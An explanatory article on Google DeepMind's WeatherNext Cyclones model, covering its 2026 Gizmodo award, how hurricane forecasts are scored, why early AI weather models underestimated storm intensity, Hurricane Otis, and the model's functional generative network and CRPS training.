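# WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's award-winning hurricane forecasting model

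## The award and the forecasting problem behind it

WeatherNext Cyclones is an AI model that forecasts where a tropical cyclone will go, how strong it will get and how far its winds will reach. Google DeepMind and Google Research developed it, and US hurricane forecasters used it in live operations in 2025. On 28 September 2026, the news site Gizmodo named Google DeepMind a winner of its 2026 Science Fair for the model.

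The Science Fair is a news site's editorial prize. In *The Winners of the 2026 Gizmodo Science Fair*, Dvorsky (2026) introduced the fourth annual edition and said the site would reveal its ten winners one per weekday from 21 September to 2 October. The first award went to the University of Florida and its collaborators for finding the building blocks of life in ancient Martian clay. The prize reflects the judgement of journalists rather than a scientific society, so the case for the model has to rest on the evidence they cited.

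*Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) gave Gizmodo's reasons for the award. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the model helped forecasters predict the storm's sudden strengthening and its Jamaican landfall with about 80% confidence five days ahead. A study in *Nature* later reported state-of-the-art accuracy across many storms. The model can also generate up to 1,000 scenarios for one storm, which helps forecasters see "gray swans", events that are physically plausible but so rare that the training data hold few examples. Google has also opened the code, so weather services that lack the computing power for traditional forecasting can use the model. As context, Lapointe noted that average cyclone intensity could rise by 1% to 10% at 2°C of global warming.

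Two of these points need correcting. Lapointe attributed the 80% to the forecast of the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US government centre that issues official hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's own account, *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic* (2026), attributes the figure to the model, whose output NHC forecasters weighed alongside physics-based models, satellites and aircraft data.

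The "extra day" in Gizmodo's headline is an average over many cyclones from 2023 and 2024, before Melissa formed. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's announcement of the *Nature* study, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In an interview with Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*, Ferran Alet, one of the model's developers, credited "the additional day of warning" with letting Jamaican authorities prepare for Melissa. The model may well have given them more time, but the 24-hour average doesn't show how much.

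The model goes by several names. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* study by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, shortens it to WN-C. NHC charts label its average forecast GDMI, some data files use FNV3, and Google's posts often call it just "WeatherNext", the name of a whole family of weather models.

### What a hurricane forecast contains

A tropical cyclone is a large rotating storm that forms over warm ocean. Warm, moist air rises and leaves low pressure beneath it, more air flows in, and the Earth's rotation makes the circulation spin. People call these storms hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific and typhoons in the western Pacific. Google DeepMind estimates that they have caused more than 700,000 deaths and $1.4 trillion in economic losses over the past 50 years.

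The NHC, in Miami, issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. It is also the World Meteorological Organization's regional centre for those waters and provides forecasts and warnings for nearly 30 countries, which is why a US office was forecasting a landfall in Jamaica.

Every six hours, NHC forecasters estimate where a storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's yearly audit of its own work. These intervals are called lead times. The track is the line of positions, and the intensity is the highest sustained surface wind, averaged over one minute and given in knots (one knot is about 1.15 mph).

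Forecasters also estimate the storm's size by predicting its wind radii, the distances from the centre that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots will reach in each of the storm's four quarters. Tropical-storm-force winds start at 34 knots and hurricane-force winds at 64, so the radii show which towns are forecast to get each. They are also the hardest part of the forecast to check, because much of the ocean has no surface wind measurements.

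Most people know the forecast as a cone on a map. The National Hurricane Center draws the cone from a set of circles along the predicted track, each sized to contain two-thirds of its track forecast errors from the past five years, according to its *Forecast Verification* pages. The cone shows only the likely path of the storm's centre. Damaging winds can reach well outside it, and the centre itself can end up outside it about a third of the time.

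Forecasters base their forecasts on computer guidance. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus aids blend several models, and the better ones weight each model by its record and correct its known biases. Many centres also run an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts, called members, from the same starting time. Forecasters can be more confident when the members stay close together than when they spread apart.

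Speed also matters, because even a model with good physics is at a disadvantage if it finishes late. The forecast for the cycle that begins at 12:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is published at 15:00, but the main US global model does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters have to use the 06:00 run instead and shift it to match the storm's latest observed position and strength.

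### How forecasters score a forecast

When the season is over, the NHC compares each forecast with the best track, its after-the-fact record of where the storm went and how strong it was. Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast and best-track positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds. If a storm reached 120 knots, forecasts of 100 and 140 knots would both have an error of 20 knots.

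Analysts deliberately smooth the best track to remove short wobbles that a record with one entry every six hours cannot capture. The official position of a well-observed hurricane can therefore be 5 to 10 miles from where its eye was at that hour. This difference hardly matters for a five-day forecast, but it limits how small the measured errors can be at short lead times.

Raw errors also depend on the weather. Some seasons bring well-behaved storms and some do not. To allow for this, the NHC calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline:

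skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For track, the baseline extrapolates from the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, without using data on the surrounding atmosphere. If the baseline's error is 200 nautical miles and the forecast's error is 60, the forecast has 70% skill. A forecast with zero skill is only as accurate as the baseline.

Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, found that official intensity errors in the 2024 Atlantic season were above the five-year average at most lead times, but the forecasters' intensity skill was close to its all-time high. The storms were much harder to predict that year, which raised the baseline's errors by up to 47%.

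The *Nature* study's headline result uses another measure, the lead-time advantage, which is how much further ahead a newer model can forecast with the same average error as an older one. For example, if an older model missed a storm's position by an average of 110 km two days ahead, and a newer model missed by the same average distance three days ahead, the newer model would have an advantage of 24 hours at that error.

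The newer model's advantage in hours depends on the error at which the two models are compared. The older model's error reaches 60 km after 24 hours. The newer model's reaches it after about 40 hours, if its error grows steadily between one day and two, so the advantage at that level is only about 16 hours. These errors are averages, and the newer model's three-day forecast might miss by 30 km on one storm and 250 km on the next.

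An extra day of accuracy also doesn't automatically put a warning out a day sooner. The NHC issues watches for US coasts about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. A better model helps forecasters judge which stretch of coast to name at those times. People would get more time only if officials acted earlier on longer-range forecasts or agencies published forecasts further ahead. Alet told Hunt that some agencies want to extend their public forecasts from five days to seven.

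### Why track and intensity called for different models

Track is the easier problem because a hurricane drifts in surrounding air currents that are much larger than the storm. WeatherNation's *The State of Hurricane Forecasting* explains that these currents cover such a wide area that global models can usually detect them and predict how they will change over several days. The models need to cover the whole planet, since the weather that will turn a storm days from now may be an ocean away today, but their resolution can be fairly coarse.

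A cyclone's intensity depends on heat, moisture and thunderstorms close to its core, which a coarse model blurs. The model divides the atmosphere into large grid cells and holds one wind value for each, so it averages the narrow ring of violent wind around the eye with calmer air nearby and makes the storm too weak. To forecast intensity better, modellers built regional models with a much finer grid over a limited area. But these models include less of the global atmosphere, so their track forecasts tend to be less accurate.

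In the NHC's scores for the Atlantic from 2022 to 2024, Cangialosi and Martinez found that the best individual model for track was the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But it had little to no skill on intensity, meaning it did about as well as the simple baseline. The best individual intensity models at most lead times were two regional ones run by the US weather agency NOAA, HWRF (the Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting system) and HMON, though HWRF was among the weaker models for track.

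This was a tendency with exceptions. NOAA's own global model was only slightly behind the leading group on intensity in those same years. Forecasters had also long worked around the problem by taking the track from one set of models and the intensity from another, or by using consensus aids, which beat most individual models on both.

Still, the workaround has a drawback, because a storm's track and intensity depend on each other. A storm weakens if it crosses a mountainous island, but may not if it passes 100 km to the south over warm water. Even the NHC's simple intensity baseline needs a predicted track to estimate how much the storm will decay over land. A regional model with excellent physics can therefore get the intensity wrong if it has the wrong track, which is why a single model that forecasts both is attractive.

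### Half a century of progress, mostly on track

Forecasters were improving steadily long before AI arrived. The National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* gives the average miss for tropical storms and hurricanes in each decade, here rounded to the nearest nautical mile (1.85 km):

| Decade | One day ahead | Two days ahead | Three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 116 | 253 | 384 |
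| 1980s | 111 | 226 | 345 |
| 1990s | 85 | 157 | 233 |
| 2000s | 57 | 104 | 154 |

The table shows how much lead time forecasts gained each decade. The three-day error in the 2000s (154) was about the same as the two-day error in the 1990s (157), a gain of one day. Forecasts gained almost as much from the 1980s to the 1990s, but far less from the 1970s to the 1980s, perhaps seven hours at three days. Meteorologists' rule of thumb of one day of lead time per decade therefore fits the later decades well but the first one badly.

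KIVI-TV's *National Hurricane Center says 2024 forecast tracks broke records for accuracy* illustrates this with a hypothetical NHC forecast, made three days ahead, of a landfall near Tampa. In 1990, the average error around that point would have stretched from Alabama to northern Cuba. By 2023, it covered Florida's west coast from near Cedar Key to Sanibel Island.

Longer forecasts also became worth making. National Hurricane Center forecasters began producing four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but kept them internal until 2003, according to notes in an earlier edition of the center's error table. In 2024, a record year for Atlantic track accuracy at every lead time, the average five-day error was 115 nautical miles, about the same as the one-day error in the 1970s. The samples differ slightly because the recent figures include weak depressions. The five-day error went back up to 162 nautical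 miles in 2025.

Alet and colleagues attribute the gains to faster computers, more and better observations, and improvements in data assimilation, the step that merges observations into a model's estimate of the current atmosphere. They also measured improvement in ENS, ECMWF's global ensemble, which became one of their main points of comparison. Between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, the lead time at which ENS's average track error reached 300 km grew by about 22 hours. This comparison is rough because the two periods contain different storms, though pooling ten years at a time reduces much of the effect of chance. In the eastern North Pacific, however, the NHC's track errors had nearly stopped falling by 2024, after a large drop since 1990.

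Better satellites and faster computers greatly improved forecasts of hurricane tracks between 1970 and 2010. Forecasts of intensity, or wind speed, changed little, and Alet and colleagues report that official Atlantic intensity errors did not improve substantially over that period. For the early part of the period, they rely on a 2010 conference paper by Mark DeMaria, a hurricane researcher and one of their co-authors. The National Hurricane Center's published series of intensity errors starts only in 1990.

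That changed around 2010, when NOAA launched the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project and put much of the money into HWRF, a regional model with a fine grid. HWRF simulated the ocean as well as the atmosphere, which matters because hurricanes draw their energy from warm water. Researchers credit the programme with much of the improvement in official intensity forecasts over the following decade. Alet and colleagues estimate that HWRF gained about 31 hours of lead time, at an average error of 15 knots, between 2009–2014 and 2019–2024. Google's claim that WeatherNext Cyclones delivered a decade's worth of progress is based on comparisons with this figure and the 22 hours for ENS.

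Official forecasts improved less than one might expect from HWRF's 31 hours. The National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Intensity Forecast Errors* gives a two-day intensity error of between 10 and 13 knots for every year from 2014 to 2020, and 11.4 knots for 2024. In the center's yearly figures, the two-day track error fell by about 30% over the ten years to 2024, from 65 nautical miles to 45. The official improvement was smaller partly because recent storms have been harder to predict, so skill improved more than raw error did. Official forecasts also already drew on several models, so one model's gains need not carry over in full.

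The hardest cases are storms that undergo rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) within 24 hours. People can go to bed expecting a weak storm and wake up to a major hurricane. Cangialosi and Martinez found that official forecasts for these episodes were too low by an average of 26 knots in 2010–2014 and 16 knots in 2020–2024. The forecasts improved, but the typical error was still large enough to put a storm in the wrong category. The Atlantic had 34 such episodes in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous ten years.

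In 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, and hit Acapulco on Mexico's Pacific coast. Physics-based models had failed to predict that it would strengthen so much, communities were unprepared, and dozens of people died. AI weather models were already competing with the best physics-based models at predicting a storm's track, but Alet told Lapointe that they were even worse at predicting its intensity. In August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI models still tended to underestimate how strong storms would get.

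## Early AI weather models predicted storm paths but not storm strength, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, technology companies began releasing global weather models built as neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. These models learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, and they contain no equations for the motion or heat of the air. NVIDIA's FourCastNet (2022) was one of the first, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in 2023.

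### How an AI weather model works

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by ECMWF. Past observations did not cover the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF estimated the rest by running a 2016 version of its physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with the observations made at the time. ERA5 describes the global atmosphere hour by hour, with a grid spacing of about 31 km. AI developers usually convert it to a quarter-degree grid, which has a spacing of about 28 km at the equator and roughly a million points. For WeatherNext Cyclones, Alet and colleagues used the years from 1979 to early 2018 at six-hour intervals, with temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere.

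In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at, say, 12:00 and calculates the state at 18:00. The training program compares the result with ERA5 and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, with examples from many years.

To forecast further ahead, the model repeats the step on its own output. A model with a six-hour step needs 40 steps for a ten-day forecast, and some models use 12-hour steps. Any mistake carries into the next step, which could make the earliest models' forecasts badly wrong. The first version of FourCastNet produced three typhoon forecasts in 2023 with winds above 500 knots, more than three times as strong as a Category 5 hurricane's.

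Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing, but running a forecast takes very little. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) ran FourCastNet on a mid-range server with one graphics processor and produced a ten-day global forecast in about a minute. The models still depend on conventional forecasting because they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by a weather centre's physics-based system.

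### GraphCast and GenCast

Alet told Lapointe that the Google DeepMind team at first wanted only to forecast everyday weather. GraphCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere, which together show how the weather is changing, and calculates the next state in one pass. The same starting data always produce the same single forecast.

GraphCast's developers compared its cyclone tracks for storms from 2018 to 2021 with those of ECMWF's main single forecast, which comes from one of the best models for predicting storm tracks. GraphCast had the lower median error, by about 10% at five days, according to a summary by DeMaria and colleagues.

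GenCast, published at the end of 2024, produces an ensemble of forecasts using diffusion, a method also common in AI image generators. The model starts with random noise in place of the next weather map and removes the noise over several passes, guided by the two previous maps, until a plausible map remains. Each run starts with different noise, so it produces a different forecast for the ensemble.

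In a test on storms from 2023, *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) found that GenCast's track forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison is less strict than NHC's own method because it was not limited to storms that every model had predicted. Most of the models, including the physics-based ones, gave a usable forecast in fewer than half of the cases.

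### The 2024 test by NHC's rules

Developers had each scored their models differently, which made it hard to tell what the models would add at a forecasting centre. DeMaria and colleagues therefore used NHC's verification software to test four of them: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet. DeMaria and two of those colleagues, James Franklin and Kate Musgrave, later co-authored the *Nature* study of WeatherNext Cyclones.

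The test included more than 1,200 forecasts and covered every tropical cyclone in the northern hemisphere from May to November 2023, including weak depressions. None of the models had been trained on data from 2023. All four started from the same analysis from NOAA's global model, the GFS.

An AI weather model of this kind produces maps of wind and pressure, so the researchers also needed a program to find the storm on them. Their program looked for the strongest circulation about 1.5 km up and took the highest surface wind nearby as the storm's intensity. They tested it on GFS forecasts, and the errors were nearly the same as with NOAA's more elaborate program. They compared all the forecasts with the best track, using only cases that every model in a comparison had forecast.

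Three of the four AI models had track errors similar to ECMWF's, while the errors of the first version of FourCastNet were closer to those of the GFS. GraphCast was the most accurate for forecasts four or more days ahead, with errors up to 13% smaller than ECMWF's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tested the forecasts as NHC would have to use them, taking each one from the previous model run and applying the usual shift. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, GraphCast's errors were 15% smaller than those of the best conventional model at four days and 28% smaller at five. Adding all four AI models to a consensus of conventional ones cut its five-day track error by 11%. NHC's five-day track forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year, so the 11% cut equaled more than five years of progress.

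The models forecast intensity very poorly. The average error grew quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots after three days, enough for a forecast to show a Category 3 hurricane as a tropical storm. The average bias was almost as large, because nearly every forecast was too weak. Shifting the forecasts to match the storm's current strength removed part of the bias, but the models still did worse than NHC's simple baseline.

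The AI models also made the same kind of error. Their intensity forecasts differed from one another by less than half as much as those of four conventional models did, so their agreement would have given forecasters false confidence.

### Why the storms came out too weak

The forecasts were too weak partly because the coarse grid blurs the core of a storm, as it does in physics-based global models. The eye of a small hurricane can be less than 20 km across, so a single cell about 28 km wide can cover all of it and part of the ring of strongest wind. ERA5 also blurs storm cores because it comes from a model with a similar grid, so an AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still make hurricanes too weak.

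But this can't be the full explanation. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts started about 20 knots too weak, but their bias stayed roughly constant. The AI models' bias was larger within 12 hours and kept growing for about three days.

DeMaria and colleagues suspected that the models failed to predict storm strength because of how they were trained. Most early models were trained to minimize average squared error, which favors blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to be in either of two grid cells, with winds of 100 knots in the cell it occupies and 20 knots in the other. A forecast that picks one cell is perfect half the time and wrong by 80 knots in both cells the other half, so its expected total squared error is 6,400. A forecast of 60 knots in both cells is always wrong by 40 knots in each, so its total squared error is 3,200. The blurred forecast scores better, even though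 the storm has 100-knot winds wherever it is.

To test the idea, the researchers built an artificial storm. Its wind rose steadily from the centre to a peak of 53 knots at 40 km, then fell with the square root of the distance. They moved the storm by 15 km, a typical six-hour track error, and found the peak wind and the size of the ring of strongest wind that gave the smallest squared error against the original. They repeated this 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast. By day five the ring was about twice as wide, and by the end the storm was about as weak as those in the AI forecasts.

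The experiment was simple, but storms in actual AI forecasts showed the same pattern. They weakened faster in the first day than those in the experiment, probably because ERA5's bias added to the effect. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds stayed at 100 to 105 knots for a day, while the storm in Pangu-Weather's forecast quickly lost its strong inner winds and grew wider.

Averaging physics-based forecasts blurs them in the same way. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) includes a case study of Hurricane Laura (2020), in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted the track well but not the strength. The average of ECMWF's ensemble also missed the strength, because it mixed storms in different places. ECMWF's single forecast did not have this problem.

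GenCast avoids much of the blurring because each member of its ensemble is one possible state of the weather rather than an average of many. But it also learned from ERA5, and the winds on its maps were still too weak.

### Estimating wind from pressure

A storm's central pressure offers a partial way around this. The area of low pressure is much broader than the ring of strongest wind, so a coarse grid represents it better, and storms with lower pressure generally have stronger winds. In 1977, the meteorologists Atkinson and Holliday expressed the relationship as a formula:

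wind in knots = 6.7 × (1010 − central pressure in millibars)^0.644

The formula converts a pressure of 980 millibars to a wind speed of about 60 knots, and 950 millibars to about 94. To compare GenCast more fairly with WeatherNext Cyclones, Alet and colleagues adjusted the formula's constants and used it to calculate wind from GenCast's pressure forecasts, instead of reading the wind off its maps. This significantly reduced GenCast's average intensity error and its tendency to underestimate intensity, at lead times from one to seven days.

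The formula for estimating wind from pressure gives the same value for any two storms with the same pressure, even though their winds can differ considerably depending on their size and surroundings. The pressure forecast can also be wrong. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, found that ECMWF's own AI model underestimated the strength of 2025 storms in both pressure and wind. A correction learned from the model's past errors cut the average wind error from 28.9 knots to 10.8.

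### Hurricane Otis

Hurricane Otis showed in October 2023 how harmful a missed intensity forecast can be. The miss was mainly a failure of conventional forecasting. About 58 hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 2* (2023) put the winds at 35 knots and predicted that the storm would weaken by midweek. The next morning, *Tropical Storm Otis Advisory Number 5* (2023) predicted some strengthening but named heavy rain as the main threat.

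Twenty-two hours before landfall, Otis had winds of about 55 knots, and forecasters expected it to reach the coast as a hurricane. Reinhart and Reinhart (2024) estimate in *Hurricane Otis*, NHC's report on the storm, that its winds then rose by 90 knots in 21 hours, to a peak of 145 knots. Only Hurricane Patricia in 2015 had strengthened faster on record in the eastern Pacific.

Satellite estimates that afternoon put Hurricane Otis's winds at 60 to 90 knots, but an aircraft crew found winds near 110 knots. Less than ten hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) raised its forecast for the storm's strength at the coast to Category 4. Three hours later, a special discussion raised the expected peak to Category 5. Otis hit Acapulco with winds of 140 knots, killed at least 52 people and caused an estimated $12–16 billion in damage.

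People in Acapulco had a hurricane warning 21 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrived, but the forecast of a Category 5 hurricane came less than seven hours before landfall.

Reinhart and Reinhart's scores show how badly the guidance did. These are the average intensity errors two days ahead, over the six forecasts that can be compared:

| Forecast | Error (knots) |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 30.0 |
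| NHC official forecast | 51.7 |
| HCCA, a consensus aid | 52.2 |
| ECMWF global model | 56.5 |
| HWRF regional model | 56.7 |
| GFS global model | 62.7 |
| HAFS-A, a version of HWRF's successor | 65.2 |

The official intensity forecast error for Otis was about four times its recent average. The regional models HWRF and HAFS-A did no better than ECMWF's global model, despite their finer grids. HMON, another regional model, did only slightly better, with an error of 53.2 knots, so higher resolution alone was not enough. Wind shear, a change of wind with height, can tear a storm apart. Forecasts had shown stronger shear than Otis met, and some models had the storm dissipating before it reached land.

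The errors in strength also affected the track. In the GFS, a weak Otis drifted offshore and never reached Mexico. ECMWF's version was stronger, though still far too weak, and the surrounding winds carried it towards Acapulco. ECMWF had the best track forecasts of any model, with an average error of 63 nautical miles two days ahead, compared with 241 for the GFS.

The AI models of the time would not have forecast Otis's strength either. In *Kunyu*, Ni (2023) ran several of them on data from four days before the storm's peak. GraphCast produced little more than a weak rotation, and other models trained to minimize average error produced a weak tropical storm. Ni's own model, Kunyu, which was trained partly to make its maps look realistic, came closest, with a moderate to strong tropical storm. This is a single case chosen by the developer of a competing model, but it fits the pattern in the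 larger test. ERA5 also greatly underestimated Otis, so even a model trained on ERA5's record of the storm would not have learned its true strength.

Lapointe presents Otis as an example of the problem WeatherNext Cyclones was meant to solve, though the developers' comments in the article are about AI's poor intensity forecasts in general. Tom Andersson, one of the developers, became interested in weather models after experts explained that AI could not yet predict storm intensity reliably enough for real use, according to Fortune (2025). "We were very motivated to fix this problem," Andersson told Lapointe. To do so, the team trained a model on expert records of past cyclones as well as on ERA5.

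## How the model generates many different forecasts

WeatherNext Cyclones is a global weather model that also forecasts cyclones. The global part is a functional generative network (FGN), which can produce many different forecasts from the same starting weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, a June 2025 preprint by Alet, Price and colleagues, introduced the design, and the *Nature* study later incorporated it. Google's general weather model, WeatherNext 2, also uses the design.

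An ensemble has to account for two sources of uncertainty. The model's coarse grid leaves out fine detail, so two atmospheres that match on the grid can still develop differently. An FGN represents this missing detail with random numbers. The model also has flaws because it learned from a limited number of past years, and the FGN represents these with several separately trained networks.

Physics-based ensembles usually vary the starting weather as well, because nobody can observe it exactly. WeatherNext Cyclones does not vary it, and Alet and colleagues told *Nature*'s referees that they treat the starting conditions as exactly known.

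### How 32 random numbers change a forecast

Like GraphCast, the model calculates each new map of the world's weather from the previous two, in six-hour steps. Each map covers six variables at each of 13 heights, and six more at the surface. With about a million grid points, each map contains 87 million numbers.

Before each step, the program draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and feeds them into the network's normalisation layers. These layers keep the values inside the network within a manageable range by rescaling them to a standard average and spread. They then multiply the values by a scale and add a shift. In most networks the scales and shifts stay fixed after training, but in an FGN they depend on the 32 random numbers. One draw might produce a scale of 1.02 for a certain value and the next a scale of 0.97, with similar changes in normalisation layers throughout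 the network.

Changing the scales and shifts has the same effect as changing the network itself. The preprint expresses this as a formula:

network settings = average settings + Δ × random numbers

Δ is a table of numbers that determines how far each setting moves for a given draw. The model learns the average settings and Δ in training. Each draw acts as a slightly different weather model. The name includes "functional" because the randomness is in the function that calculates the weather, not in the weather map. Some physics-based ensembles also randomly vary settings in their equations.

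The same 32 numbers apply to the whole planet, but their effect on the forecast varies by location because the network combines them with local conditions. A single draw of these numbers might push an Atlantic storm slightly east and deepen an area of low pressure over Siberia.

The program draws 32 new random numbers for every step of every ensemble member. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, so 1,920 random numbers determine how one member differs from another that uses the same network.

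The four networks add further variety. They have the same design and training data, but their training began from different random settings, so they learned to forecast somewhat differently. Each member uses one network throughout its forecast. In the standard ensemble of 50, two networks produce 13 members each and the other two produce 12 each.

A referee asked what would happen with fewer than four networks. Alet and colleagues replied that they had informally tried more than four and seen no significant gain, but they did not publish a systematic comparison. While developing the preprint's model, the team discarded and replaced one network because it sometimes produced unstable forecasts.

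### Inside the network

Each network is very similar to GenCast's, with an encoder, a transformer and a decoder. The encoder transfers the weather data from the grid's million points to a mesh of about 41,000 points. The developers made the mesh by taking an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times over. The mesh points are a little over 100 km apart everywhere, whereas the points of a latitude–longitude grid get closer together near the poles.

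The transformer then predicts how the weather will change. It stores 768 numbers at each mesh point and updates them in 24 layers. In each layer, a point receives a weighted mix of the numbers at other points. The weights depend on the data, so the points where a storm is now can have large weights in the update for a point in its path. Finally, the decoder converts the result back to the original grid.

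GenCast's transformer is smaller than FGN's, with 16 layers and 512 numbers per point, but GenCast has to run its network about 40 times for each 12-hour step because it removes noise from the map gradually. A 15-day GenCast forecast needs about 1,200 passes through the network, compared with 60 for FGN. Each FGN pass takes longer because the network is larger, so FGN is about eight times faster overall.

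A test by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA supports the idea that the single pass accounts for the speed. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues trained nearly the same network in several ways. On one graphics processor, the version that removes noise gradually took 88 seconds for a six-hour step, while the single-pass version took 3.3 seconds.

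FGN first learns to forecast one step at a time. In the last stage of training, it forecasts up to eight steps in a row, or two days, and the training program scores them all. Alet and colleagues found that without this stage, roughly one forecast in 1,000 had broken down into unphysical patterns by day 15. They found no such cases in models trained with it.

### How the score rewards honest spread

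The FGN's training uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead of squared error, which blurred the early AI models' forecasts. The CRPS compares a whole set of forecasts with what happened. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the truth minus half the average distance between one forecast and another, and a lower score is better.

The training program makes two forecasts at a time, each with its own random numbers. If the forecasts are *a* and *b* and the true value is *y*, the score is:

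score = ½ × (|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½ × |a − b|

Suppose the true wind is 115 knots and the two forecasts are 90 and 110. They miss by 25 and 5 knots, an average of 15. Subtracting half the 20-knot gap between them gives a score of 15 − 10 = 5. Two forecasts of 100 knots would also miss by an average of 15, but with no gap to subtract, they would score 15.

This is the "fair" version of the score. A simpler version also counts the zero distance between each forecast and itself, which halves the credit for spread when there are two forecasts. The first pair would then score 10 instead of 5, and training would favour ensembles with too little spread.

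The model can't get a good score just by making its forecasts very different. With two forecasts, the fair score is zero if the truth lies between them. Otherwise, it equals the distance from the truth to the nearer forecast. The model draws the two forecasts independently, so it can't ensure that one is too high and the other too low. If it spreads them too widely, both will often be far from the truth on the same side.

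For example, imagine that a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 90 or 110 knots. These are the average scores for four ways of forecasting them:

| Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 100 knots | 10 |
| Always 110 knots | 10 |
| 90 or 110 knots, equally often | 5 |
| 70 or 130 knots, equally often | 15 |

A model scores best when its forecasts vary exactly as much as the weather does. More generally, no set of forecasts can score better on average than one that matches the true probabilities. Statisticians call such a score "strictly proper".

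The calculation needs at least two forecasts. Alet and colleagues told the referees that using more than two would make each training step less noisy, but they preferred to devote the computing time to a greater variety of dates.

### The puzzle of realistic maps

The training program calculates this score separately for every variable at every grid point and then takes a weighted average. The score for a single step doesn't measure whether the values at neighbouring points are consistent, so a model could do well at every point and still produce maps of impossible weather.

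In a simple example, a storm is equally likely to hit two neighbouring towns, bringing winds of 60 knots to both, or miss both, leaving winds of 20 knots. One model draws a single outcome for both towns, while another draws an outcome for each town separately. Both models score 10 on average at each town, so the training score does not favour either. But half of the second model's forecasts give one town a storm and the other light winds, which never happens in this example.

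Statisticians call the probabilities at a single point "marginal" and the probabilities of whole maps "joint". The difference matters for cyclones because a forecast storm only makes sense if its low pressure, rotating winds and warm centre are in the same place.

In practice, the FGN's maps do fit together. Alet and colleagues think this is because the model uses so little randomness. All the variation within a step comes from 32 random numbers, which act through settings shared by the whole globe. They speculate that the easiest way for the model to get good scores at all 87 million outputs is to learn how the outputs vary together. They acknowledge that this is an intuition and does not guarantee realistic maps.

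One experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Training on several steps in a row could indirectly teach a model some coherence, because an incoherent map would make the next step's forecast worse. The team therefore trained a smaller FGN on single steps only, with one network of GenCast's size and the same 12-hour steps. This version still generally beat GenCast in tests of spatial structure, even though GenCast's training teaches it to produce whole maps.

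Other researchers have found different ways to get coherent maps. Kossaifi and colleagues used 3,328 random numbers instead of 32 and added a second score for the amount of detail at each scale. Their model trained stably, so using few random numbers is not the only solution. However, its ensemble had too little spread, and its forecasts were worse than GenCast's for the first two days. *Vernier* (2026) describes a model for fine-scale surface weather. One version of the model multiplies the random numbers by a description of the local weather, so the spread can differ from place to place.

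*FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA model, also examined whether training with CRPS would produce realistic maps. It reported no visible blurring in one forecast run out to 60 days. This is weaker evidence for FGN's approach, because it rests on a single forecast judged by eye and the model's training also scored spatial detail. *STIPP* (2026), a study of local forecasts in the French Alps, notes that there is no fundamental guarantee that scoring points separately will work, but there is mounting evidence that it does for weather.

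### A referee's doubt and the tests offered in reply

One of *Nature*'s referees was initially unconvinced, arguing that an ensemble could have the right spread at each point and still distort the structure of the atmosphere, such as the links between variables or the amount of detail at different scales. The referee also said that randomly varying the network's settings might make long forecasts drift away from plausible weather, and asked for tests of whether the uncertainty was realistic across whole maps.

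Alet and colleagues replied with several tests, most of which they had already run on the preprint's model. In one test, they pooled the forecasts over regions between 120 km and 3,828 km across, taking the average or highest value in each region and calculating the CRPS of that value. Pooling reveals the kind of error in the two-town example. For the average wind over both towns, the model that draws one shared outcome still scores 10, but the model that draws separate outcomes scores 12.5.

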